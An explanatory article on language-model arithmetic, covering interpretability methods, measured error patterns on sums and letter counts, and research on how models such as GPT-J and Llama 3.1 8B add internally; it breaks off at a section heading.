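# Can a model be relied on when nobody knows how it does simple arithmetic? Testing, mechanism and assurance

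## What does it mean that a model's workings are unknown even on a simple task?

A language model is a neural network that continues a given text piece by piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. If a user asks one of them to add 47 and 25, it will almost certainly answer 72. But no programmer gave it a method for adding, and its developers cannot in general write down the steps it took to reach 72. Those steps are the model's mechanism. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out a trained network's mechanism by examining what goes on inside it.

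A model's workings are unknown in the sense that researchers have no complete account of how any widely used model adds. They have worked out sizeable parts of the process in a few models, and anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Anthropic, which develops Claude, says that the strategies a model learns in training are inscrutable to its developers, who do not understand how it does most of what it does. This matters because people rely on the answers, and with most software, part of the reason to rely on it is that somebody knows how it works.

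### A written program and a trained network

A program that adds two whole numbers takes a few lines. It starts at the rightmost column, adds the two digits and any carry, writes the last digit of the result, carries a 1 if the result is 10 or more, and moves one column left. The specification, which states exactly what the correct output is for every allowed input, is even shorter. For any whole numbers A and B, the output must be A + B.

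A reader can check the program against that specification without running it. After k columns, the number written so far plus 10^k times the current carry equals the sum of the last k digits of A and the last k digits of B. This holds before the program starts, because both sides are zero. Each step preserves it, because the step only splits a column's total into a digit to write and a carry. So it still holds after the last column, and the output is A + B. This argument covers every pair of numbers, including pairs that no one will ever enter.

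*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Training starts with a network full of random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them so that the network's predictions fit a very large body of text slightly better each time. The resulting numbers are called weights. Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights Meta has published, has about eight billion of them. Anyone can download them, but none has a label saying what it does, such as "tens digit".

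A model may also learn a method of arithmetic different from the one taught in school. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to use a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, to do modular addition (addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2). Researchers worked this out only in retrospect, and they could not have done so from the network's correct answers alone.

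### From question to answer

Before a model processes a question, software cuts the text into tokens, which may hold one digit or several. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers of how models fail at addition, reports that GPT-5's software groups digits in threes from the left, so that 12345 becomes "123" and "45". In the sum 12345 + 678, the 5 is therefore in a two-digit token, while the 8 that belongs under it is in a three-digit one. Whatever method the network uses to add, it starts from tokens that do not line up in columns.

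A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input to the next output token. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They differ from one question to the next, while the weights stay the same.

Each layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes the usual division of labour, in which attention moves information between token positions and the MLP works on each position separately. For each position, attention computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then adds in a weighted mixture of what is there. So if the 47 and the 25 occupy different positions, the model needs attention to bring them together. The MLP multiplies a position's list of numbers by a table of weights,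 applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by another table.

Both parts add to the list and leave the old contents in the sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a layer as turning the list h into h + Attn(h) + MLP(h′), where h′ is h + Attn(h), ignoring some rescaling. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to score every token in its vocabulary and outputs a high-scoring one, here "72". For a longer answer, the new token is added to the input and the model runs again. As Bie and colleagues note, a model therefore writes the answer to a long sum from left to right, whereas the school method goes from right to left. The model writes the leading digits before any of the columns whose carries might change them.

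Every step in this is ordinary arithmetic, and someone with enough patience could do it all on paper. They would get the same answer, 72, but would probably know no more than before about how the network adds.

### How researchers look inside

Researchers have a few methods for getting from billions of multiplications to an explanation like "this part works out the carry", and some methods support much stronger claims than others.

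Of these methods, probing takes the least work. Suppose someone suspects that a model represents whether the units column produces a carry. They run the model on thousands of sums, record the activations at some layer, and train a small separate classifier to predict "carry" or "no carry" from the recordings. If the classifier does well on fresh sums, the information is present in the activations, but this is only a correlation. The later layers may never use the information, and Barez and colleagues warn that it can simply be left over from earlier processing. A flexible enough probe may even be doing the sum itself from the digits. One safeguard they describe is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. Failure is also hard to interpret, since the information may be there in a form that this probe cannot extract.

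To show that a model uses a component, researchers have to interfere with that component. Ablation means removing or overwriting it, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and checking whether the answers get worse. This gives causal evidence that the component matters, but doesn't show what it contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that activations carry many bits of information at once, and that an ablation will disturb the model if any of those bits matter. A component might be essential to addition only because it encodes that the text is in English.

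Patching is more selective. The experimenter picks two inputs that differ in one respect, runs the model on one of them, saves some of the activations, and pastes these into a run on the other input. For example, 47 + 25 produces a carry in the units column, and 47 + 21 does not. Researchers could run the model on 47 + 25 but overwrite one component's activations with those from 47 + 21. If that component conveys only the carry, the answer should drop from 72 to 62. If it conveys the whole second number, the answer should be 68, and if it plays no part in the calculation, the answer should stay at 72. In practice the effect is usually partial, so researchers measure how much patching changes a score, such as how strongly the model favours "72" over "62".

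The direction of the pasting determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between spoiling a good run with activations from a bad one, which tests whether a component is necessary, and rescuing a bad run with activations from a good one, which tests whether it is sufficient. If two components each compute the carry and either is enough, spoiling one changes nothing, and an experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that it plays no role. Real networks do contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which other components made up for about 70 percent of the effect of a disabled one. They also stress that a patching result holds only for the kind of inputs used in the experiment, so a clean result on two-digit sums doesn't show how the model adds longer numbers.

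Tracing a circuit combines many such findings. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and the connections between them that researchers claim carries out a given task. One automatic method works backwards from the output, patches each connection in turn, and discards those that barely affect the answer. Another replaces the MLP layers with an approximation built from more readable units and maps how those units influence one another on a single input. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling at the time, so the method can be applied to commercial models as well as toy ones.

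A circuit is only as reliable as the interventions used to identify it, and it is nearly always incomplete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour. That may be enough for a general picture of how a model adds, but it makes reliability harder to judge, because the components outside the circuit may be the ones that handle unusual cases, where one would expect errors.

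### Correct, reliable, guaranteed

People who say that a model "can add" may mean any of several things. One is that it has been correct on the cases tried, such as a hundred random sums of 20-digit numbers. That is an observation about those hundred sums and needs no theory. Judging a model by its outputs on chosen inputs is called behavioural testing.

Calling the model reliable on 20-digit sums is a claim about how often it is right across all of them, about 8 × 10^39 pairs. The hundred successes support that claim if future sums come from the same random draw as the tested ones, but much less if future sums are of a special kind. Suppose the model fails whenever a carry has to pass through ten columns in a row that each add up to 9. Fewer than one random pair in a billion has that form, so a random test would almost never find the fault. A user whose data contained strings of nines could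 run into it every day.

A guarantee is a proven statement about all inputs in a stated range, or about the exact error rate over them. The written program has one. For a network given three-digit numbers, somebody could get one by running all 810,000 ordered pairs, although it would hold only for that wording of the question and with random token selection turned off. At 20 digits there are too many pairs to run, so a guarantee would have to come from reasoning about the weights.

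A guarantee can allow some errors. A proof that a model gets at most one sum in a thousand wrong would be a guarantee, and it would be enough for some uses. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is fit for a stated use, and anyone who builds one has to say which kind of claim it rests on.

Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural testing is weakest when it generalises from tested inputs to untested ones. Whether good results carry over depends on whether the model has acquired the right mechanism, and outputs on a test set cannot show whether it has. Two models may produce the same outputs in radically different ways, one by a general method and the other by brittle shortcuts. The difference would be harmless if the models agreed on every possible input, but testers have only seen them agree on some.

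### Why arithmetic

Few people need a language model as a calculator. Researchers use sums because there is little to dispute about an answer such as 47 + 25 = 72, whereas the quality of a legal contract summary is a matter of judgement. Grading sums still requires some decisions. Bie and colleagues remove commas and accept a reply if any number in it is correct, so a model that gives the right sum and then retracts it is still marked correct.

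New questions are also easy to generate. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, Bie and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of numbers. With most benchmarks, the questions and answers may have been in the training data, which inflates the score. A random pair of 20-digit numbers has almost certainly never appeared anywhere. The task is also hard enough to be informative, since the accuracy of the models they tested, most of them from 2025, fell as the numbers grew longer.

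A claimed mechanism for addition is useful mainly because it makes predictions that anyone can check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, count an explanation as valid mechanistic interpretability only if it gives a step-by-step causal chain and yields testable predictions. For addition, these predictions can be very specific. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), for example, proposes that models anticipate carries by looking just one column ahead. In 147 + 245 + 312 + 104, the hundreds add up to 7 and the tens to 9, so a model that looks only at the tens would miss the carry and begin its answer with a 7. But the units add up to 18, which raises the tens to 10 and makes the correct answer 808. The proposal therefore predicts, before anyone runs the model, that the first digit will be a 7 instead of an 8.

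Unlike addition, few of the tasks that people care about have an exact specification, so success in explaining addition would not show that the same methods work on legal advice. Failure would be more informative, because if researchers cannot say when a model will add correctly, even though they can easily check its answers and inspect every weight, it is hard to see how they would manage where neither the task nor the answer is well defined.

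One question is how much anyone can claim about a model's reliability from its outputs alone, and which claims require knowing the mechanism. According to Barez and colleagues, outputs alone can't support any guarantee that has to hold beyond the kind of inputs tested.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. By the predictive part of that definition, someone who understood how a model adds would also know where it fails. The remaining question is whether any explanation produced so far is that good. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) makes a more modest claim for one explanation, a general addition circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. It argues that discovering this circuit supports trusting the model on untested sums, insofar as the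 circuit remains active and controls the output. Researchers would still have to establish that it does so on any given new sum.

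## How often do language models get simple sums wrong, and in what pattern?

Language models make few mistakes on short sums and many on long ones. Bie and colleagues measured this with prompts of the form "What is A + B? Write just the answer." A and B always had the same number of digits. Each model answered 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 in total. The researchers also tried several other wordings, but none did significantly better.

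They tested GPT-4o, from 2024, and six systems from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and Gemma 3 27B, whose weights Google has published. Except for the version that could run code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The decline was uneven, and models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

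The paper plots accuracy without printing the values, but its error counts give a minimum error rate. Across all models, Bie and colleagues put 17,971 wrong answers into the two main classes described below. Even if those came from all 70,000 answers, at least a quarter were wrong. Half of the sums had more than 50 digits, though, and hardly anyone asks a chatbot to add numbers that long. GPT-5 did much better than the average. The axis on the plot of its accuracy at each length starts at 70 percent, so it apparently got at least that share right even on the longest sums.

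The grading accepts a reply if any number in it is correct, so it probably overstates the models' accuracy a little. It is strict only about odd formatting, and marks "1 234" as wrong when the sum is 1234.

A more serious gap is that Bie and colleagues don't state whether the models they tested, which they call frontier reasoning models, had hidden reasoning turned on, or what limit it had. Many recent models can write out this hidden working before they answer, and developers usually let customers choose how much. We therefore can't tell whether the reported error rates are for quick answers or careful ones, and this setting makes a very large difference on other simple tasks.

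### Slipped columns and missed carries

Most of the wrong answers look like slips in long addition. In a misalignment error, one number is shifted sideways relative to the other. Bie and colleagues count a wrong answer as misaligned if its first six digits match those of a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places in either direction. For example, the correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. Moving the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so any wrong answer that begins with 567900 counts as misaligned. There are 20 shifted sums and about a million possible six-digit openings, so a randomly chosen wrong answer would match one only about 0.002 percent of the time.

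The other common error happens at a close carry, a column whose total, including any carry coming in, is 9 or 10. In 34 + 25 the units add up to 9, and a model that carries by mistake will answer 69 instead of 59. In 34 + 26 the units add up to 10, and a model that misses the carry will answer 50 instead of 60. Bie and colleagues look only at the leftmost wrong digit, and count a close carry error if that digit is one too high next to a column of 9 or one too low next to a column of 10. These two combinations were much more frequent than any other pairing of wrong digit and neighbouring column.

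Misalignment and close carries together accounted for 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 percent of GPT-5's. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest share, at 55.6 percent. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct one and sometimes thousands of digits long.

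A misaligned answer usually has almost every digit wrong. A close carry error tends to leave most digits correct, so it is harder to spot, but a wrong digit near the front can still change the value a lot.

These classes describe only the answers. A person who carried by mistake would answer 69 to 34 + 25, but the same answer from a network doesn't show that it adds column by column or keeps anything like a carry.

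### Why multiples of three are easier

GPT-5 did significantly better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, and the gap was clearest for long numbers. The likely cause is that GPT-5's software groups digits into tokens of three from the left, since nothing in addition itself makes 75 digits easier than 74. A 75-digit number fills 25 tokens exactly, while a 74-digit number fills 24 and leaves two digits for a shorter token at the end.

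Results from other models support this explanation. GPT-4o also reads digits in threes, and Claude Opus 4.1 very probably does, since Anthropic's token-counting service adds one token for every three digits. In both, the rate of misalignment rises and falls with a period of three digits, as it does in GPT-5, and the most common slip is three places, the width of one full token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which read digits one at a time, show no such period, and their typical slip is one place.

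This is only a partial explanation, however. A and B were equally long, so the software split them at the same points and their tokens lined up. It is unclear why a short final token would make a model misalign the two numbers. Single-digit tokens would not solve the problem either, because the models that use them made more misalignment errors overall.

### How small errors add up

For close carries, Bie and colleagues propose a very simple rule. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others, and gets every other column right. Then a sum with n close carries comes out right with probability

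(1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.01 and n = 15, the chance of getting the sum right is 0.99^15, or about 86 percent. A model that handles 99 out of 100 close carries correctly would therefore get about one such sum in seven wrong. To get only one in a thousand wrong, it would have to miss no more than about one close carry in 15,000.

Under this rule, accuracy also depends heavily on which numbers people enter. In random sums, about one column in five is a close carry, so a sum with 15 of them has roughly 75 digits. If all 75 columns added up to 9, the same model would be right only about 47 percent of the time (0.99^75).

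To test the rule, Bie and colleagues used only sums with exactly 15 close carries and excluded those where the model made another kind of error. For each model, they set p to match its overall error rate on these sums, then counted the close carries it got right before its first mistake. If errors are independent, the probability of getting exactly i right before the first mistake is (1 − p)^i × p, so first mistakes should become gradually less common from left to right.

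The counts roughly followed this curve, and Gemma 3 27B fitted it best. The clearest departure was at the right-hand end, where several models made fewer mistakes at the last close carry than the rule predicts. This agrees with a general tendency for models to get the lowest digits right more often. GPT-5 made too few close carry errors on these sums to test the rule well. The researchers fitted p only at n = 15, so they did not establish that the same p would hold for sums with 5 or 30 close carries. Models also make misalignment errors, so even a correct rule for carries would overstate their total accuracy.

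### Multiplication

Models fail at shorter lengths in multiplication than in addition, as one would expect, since multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n × n small products, which then have to be added up. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50 percent accuracy when multiplying numbers of up to 8 digits, smaller models collapsed at 4 digits, and all of them failed at 15. The models could manage large numbers in addition.

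The best models are very good at arithmetic with small numbers. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tested GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on every product from 1 × 1 upwards and told it to reply with only the number. It got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right, but gave 127 × 82 as 10314 instead of 10414. The same model failed on tasks that look even easier. It gave the wrong answer when asked whether the string 11000 contains an even or odd number of 1s, and it judged a string of 11 brackets to be balanced, although an odd number of brackets can never balance. Extended reasoning did not reliably prevent the bracket error, which the "Thinking" version of GPT-5.2 often made in its web interface in January 2026.

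Small models do far worse. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications, from single-digit numbers up to three-digit by four-digit. They limited each reply to ten tokens, which left no room for working. The best model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 60.8 percent right and the worst, Llama 3.2 3B, got 25.0 percent. Two of the five were from the recent Qwen3.5 series and one was Gemma 4, so the models' age doesn't fully explain the errors.

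Bolton and colleagues also found that multiplication errors, unlike addition errors, do not cluster around borderline carries, although products that involved more carrying were harder. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7 percent of the time, against about 44 percent by chance. If the correct digit was 6, for example, the model might write 4 or 8 but rarely 5 or 7. The effect was weaker in the two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma. An error pattern found in one operation or model family may therefore not hold in another.

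### Counting letters

The best-known simple failure is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A model receives tokens instead of letters, so it can't count the letters by looking at the word. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that leading models now answer correctly when asked directly, and gives evidence that developers trained them on this answer. In November 2025, ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still got slight variations of the question wrong. Gemini failed on one that contained a misspelling with an extra r and a confusing parenthesis. These examples are selected screenshots, so they don't give an error rate.

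*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports a letter-counting test, run as a check before a different experiment. Six commercial models, without tools, answered five questions 100 times each with reasoning off, and again with high reasoning. One word was "raspberry", and the others included made-up words such as "waspbewwy", whose letter counts no model could have memorised.

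| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |

Overall accuracy rose from 80.3 percent with reasoning off to 99.3 percent with it on. The most extreme case was GPT-5.4 counting the w's in "waspbewwy", which it got right 0 times out of 100 with reasoning off and all 100 times with it on. With only five questions, the percentages depend heavily on which words the researchers chose, but a change from 0 to 100 is hard to explain by word choice.

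With reasoning off, the two Claude models, which had perfect scores, usually spelled the word out letter by letter in the visible answer, whereas the OpenAI models almost always replied with a single short sentence. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the model writes the letters down somewhere before it gives the number, and a developer's "reasoning off" switch doesn't necessarily prevent that.

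A larger test of open models confirms that tokens are part of the difficulty. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked models how many characters a string contains. On English words, with no worked examples in the prompt, accuracy without reasoning fell from 97.7 percent for single-token words to 46.2 percent for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell from 100 to 75 percent. Words with more tokens are usually longer, so length could explain some of this. But the researchers also tested random strings of the same lengths as the words, and where there was a significant difference across their tasks, the random strings were nearly always easier. The software splits random letters into shorter tokens, so each token hides fewer letters.

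Reasoning did not always help. It lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score on recognising palindromes from 95.2 percent to 88.6 percent. The best of the eight models was right only 6.75 percent of the time when copying out the characters between two given positions in a long text.

### Comparing decimals

Models have also ranked 9.11 above 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this error to tokens as well. Software often splits the numbers into "9", ".", "11" and "9", ".", "9", and comparing the last pieces would put 11 above 9. This explanation is plausible, but the split alone doesn't prove that the network compares the pieces this way.

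The measured rates come from a related but harder task, comparing two numbers written in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, was right more than 92 percent of the time and was least accurate when the numbers were close together. Among open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the best was right 70 percent of the time and the worst did no better than chance. These results do not show how often the leading models of 2026 would get 9.11 and 9.9 wrong.

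### Easy tasks and hard mathematics

Over the same period, language models have done well at mathematics that very few people can do. Bie and colleagues mention medals at international competitions and new lemmas in research papers. Bolton and colleagues point to solutions of some problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, and to the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. If a person with such results got 127 × 82 wrong, it would seem like a momentary lapse.

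Different conditions explain part of the contrast. A model working on a proof can write at length and return to earlier steps, while most of the failures above came from models that had to answer at once. GPT-5.4's results on "waspbewwy" show how much the same model's performance can differ between these conditions. But the conditions can't explain all of the contrast, because GPT-5.2 also failed on brackets with reasoning on. Sato adds that small calculations occur inside longer chains of reasoning, where one wrong product can make everything after it wrong.

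Leading commercial models now rarely miscount the letters in a short word when they write out their working, though some still do when they don't. A model like GPT-5.2 no longer has trouble multiplying two-digit numbers, but models without a calculator still make mistakes in long multiplication. For sums of 50 or 100 digits, the detailed evidence stops with the models of 2025. Finding out whether newer models still drop carries would require repeating the Google test with the reasoning setting stated.

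## How do language models add numbers internally?

Most of what researchers know about how models add comes from sums like 36 + 59, which are far shorter than the ones GPT-5 tends to get wrong. Short sums are convenient to study because some models read and write numbers below 1,000 as single tokens, so they compute the whole answer in one forward pass. Several groups have examined that pass, and their descriptions of it sound quite different.

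### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, represents a number both as something like a position on a ruler and as positions on circles, which repeat as the number grows. They ran GPT-J on every whole number from 0 to 360, recorded the activations after the first layer, and looked for repeating patterns. The clearest patterns repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a period of 100, partly because its signal was strong and partly because people count in tens.

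A pattern that repeats every 10 numbers works like a clock face with ten hours. The number 17 sits at 7, in the same place as 7 and 27, because all three leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 10. In the same way, 17 sits at 1 on a circle of 2, at 2 on a circle of 5, and at 17 on a circle of 100. A number n has the angle 2πn/T on a circle of period T, and two values, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), fix that angle. The four circles take eight values and the ruler takes one, which makes nine in all. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combination a helix, since a point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a spiral.

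Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses this helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number and pasting in activations for the right one. At the most effective layer, the real activations raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 points. Activations rebuilt from the nine helix values raised it by 7.21 points, or 86 percent as much, while a polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the original helix's result doesn't come from fitting a very flexible curve.

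Circles turn addition into rotation. To add 8 to 6 on a circle of 10, start at 6 and move on 8 places, which leads past 0 to 4. Researchers first found this "Clock" method in small networks trained only on modular addition, and *Assign and Add* (2026) confirms the same periodic mechanism in another one. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J does it in stages:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own position in the text.
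2. A few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer), mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few more attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Only a small part of the network seems to matter for addition. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads had 84 percent of the effect of patching them all. An MLP's neurons are the individual values it computes between its two tables of weights. GPT-J still completed 80 percent of the test sums when the researchers kept 1 percent of its neurons and fixed the rest at their averages. They then replaced the inputs of the neurons they had kept with formulas built from the ruler and the circles, which preserved roughly 75 percent of the performance.

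The step that does the adding is the one they could not pin down. Rotating one angle by another requires a formula such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

which multiplies a value from one number by a value from the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs do this but could not isolate the calculation. They also think that the Clock may be one method among several in the same model. And GPT-J, the model they explain in most detail, is not a very good adder. It got 80.5 percent of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 percent, but the helix for the sum had less influence on its answers.

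### The addition module in Llama 3.1 8B

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a more compact mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. The full experiments are in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026), which traces the addition largely to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, or about 0.2 percent of that MLP's neurons.

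These neurons fall into groups, each working on a circle with a particular period. The positions for 6 + 8 are as follows.

| Circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The groups work in parallel, and no step corresponds to carrying a 1. The circles of 2, 5 and 10 narrow the answer down to 4, 14, 24 and so on up to 94, and the larger circles pick out 14.

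In principle, the circle of 100 alone would be enough for any answer below 100. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small disturbance could turn 14 into 15. The numbers 14 and 15 are on opposite sides of the circle of 2, and 14 and 24 are on opposite sides of the circle of 20. Feucht and colleagues tested this by switching off the two neurons that handle the circle of 2. The model then gave less probability to the correct answer and more to its neighbours, which are odd when the answer is even and vice versa.

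The same neurons also help the model do calendar arithmetic. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does the same for weekdays and hours. The model also represents the months as a circle of 12, which would suit this task, but Feucht and colleagues could not find that circle at the place and layer where the addition happens.

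The evidence for a shared mechanism comes mainly from patching. Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping either of the two inputs of a calendar question gave the predicted answer more than 95 percent of the time. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked far less often, while swapping the result nearly always worked. So the MLP takes in the two inputs and outputs their sum. Patching activations from "6 + 8 =" into a month question tended to produce February, and the reverse tended to produce 14.

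The reverse patch sometimes produced 114. All the periods in the table divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds for calendar questions because the sums are always small.

The model could compute the correct sum and still give the wrong answer. It often missed questions like "twenty months after October", but in 63 percent of the trials it got wrong, the researchers recovered the correct sum (30 in this example) by patching its activations into an addition prompt. Many of the errors must therefore arise later, when the model converts the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how it does that.

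For plain addition, switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy from 95 to 24 percent. Keeping them and switching off the rest of that layer's MLP left accuracy at 86 percent. Every other layer was still running normally, so this doesn't mean that the 28 neurons can add by themselves. The losses came mostly from sums of two large numbers, and the researchers think they may have missed neurons with longer periods.

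They also steered the model by setting the circles to a chosen sum. For example, changing 7 to 6 for "four months after March" should turn July into June. This worked only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in a footnote on this point. Steering at ten times the normal strength can show that later layers respond to the signal, but not that the signal determines the answer at normal strength, because other signals may usually contribute as well. The patching results are better evidence here because they use activations that the model produced itself.

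Llama's design may supply the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. Each neuron in its MLPs multiplies two values, and on calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one value from each input. On plain sums, however, both values depended on both numbers in every neuron, so it is still unclear exactly how the model calculates 6 + 8. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) repeated the search for the circles in Llama 3.1 8B, found them, and reports that further training made them sharper.

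### Many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and concluded that the models had no single method for arithmetic. They tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using numbers short enough to fit in one token.

Nikankin and colleagues use the example 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number or a particular remainder. Suppose that three rules favour results between 150 and 180, even results, and results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy all three, and a fourth rule favouring results between 140 and 160 would put 158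 ahead. No single rule is enough to produce the answer, and the researchers call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

To find these neurons, they first used patching to identify a circuit, then fixed everything outside it at its average activation. They measured the model's score for the correct answer on a scale where 0 means that the whole network is fixed in this way and 1 means that it runs normally. The circuit averaged 0.96 across the four operations, tested only on problems that the model already got right. Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5 percent, were enough for high scores.

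The researchers could assign 91 percent of those neurons to at least one type of rule. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it and the problems the rule covered overlapped by more than 60 percent. The 0.96 figure is for the circuit with its real neurons in place, including whatever those neurons do that the rules fail to describe, so it doesn't mean that the rules explain 96 percent of the model's arithmetic.

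Other experiments tested the rules more directly by switching off neurons. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. The model could usually still use other rules. When the researchers switched off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

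Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly, and found that more rules applied, on average, to the ones it got wrong. However, the total support those rules gave to the correct answer was slightly lower. So the model seems to get these problems wrong because its rules support the correct answer too weakly, not because it lacks relevant rules.

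### A circuit for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found a more orderly process than a bag of rules. In *Modular Arithmetic*, they argue that separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer, even in models that read and write the entire number as one token.

In the main experiment, the researchers run a model on 347 + 231, which is 578, and on 261 + 512, which is 773. They then copy the activations of the "units" neurons from the second run into the first. If those neurons control only the last digit, the first run's answer should change to 573.

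In Llama 3 8B, the transplant changed the answer to exactly the intended number in 51 percent of cases for the units digit, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. In the much larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were only 24, 15 and 33.5 percent. The separation between digits was also imperfect, since in the smaller model the units transplant moved about 31 percentage points of probability to the intended answers and another 11 to answers in which the tens digit changed too.

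These circuits are also large. To find them, the researchers scored each neuron on how well its activation distinguished between different digit pairs in a given column, then chose the cutoff that worked best for each circuit. In Llama 3 8B, the digit circuits included about 60 percent of the MLP neurons per layer, compared with the 1.5 percent that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Many of those neurons may contribute nothing to the addition, and because so many were swapped at once, it is hard to tell which ones produced the effect.

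The sums in the main experiment avoided carries. In a follow-up, Baeumel and colleagues transplanted units from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231. The units digits now add up to 12, so an adder that passed on the carry would give 582. Across 200 such cases, the model shifted mostly towards answers like 572, with the new last digit and the old tens digit. The units circuit therefore seems to supply a digit without its carry. Something else in the network must handle carries, but the researchers did not identify it.

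The results differ for Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. When it was about to write the hundreds digit, most of its MLP neurons were sensitive to the hundreds, a smaller group was briefly sensitive to the tens, and none were sensitive to the units. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the tens group may help determine whether a carry affects the hundreds digit.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

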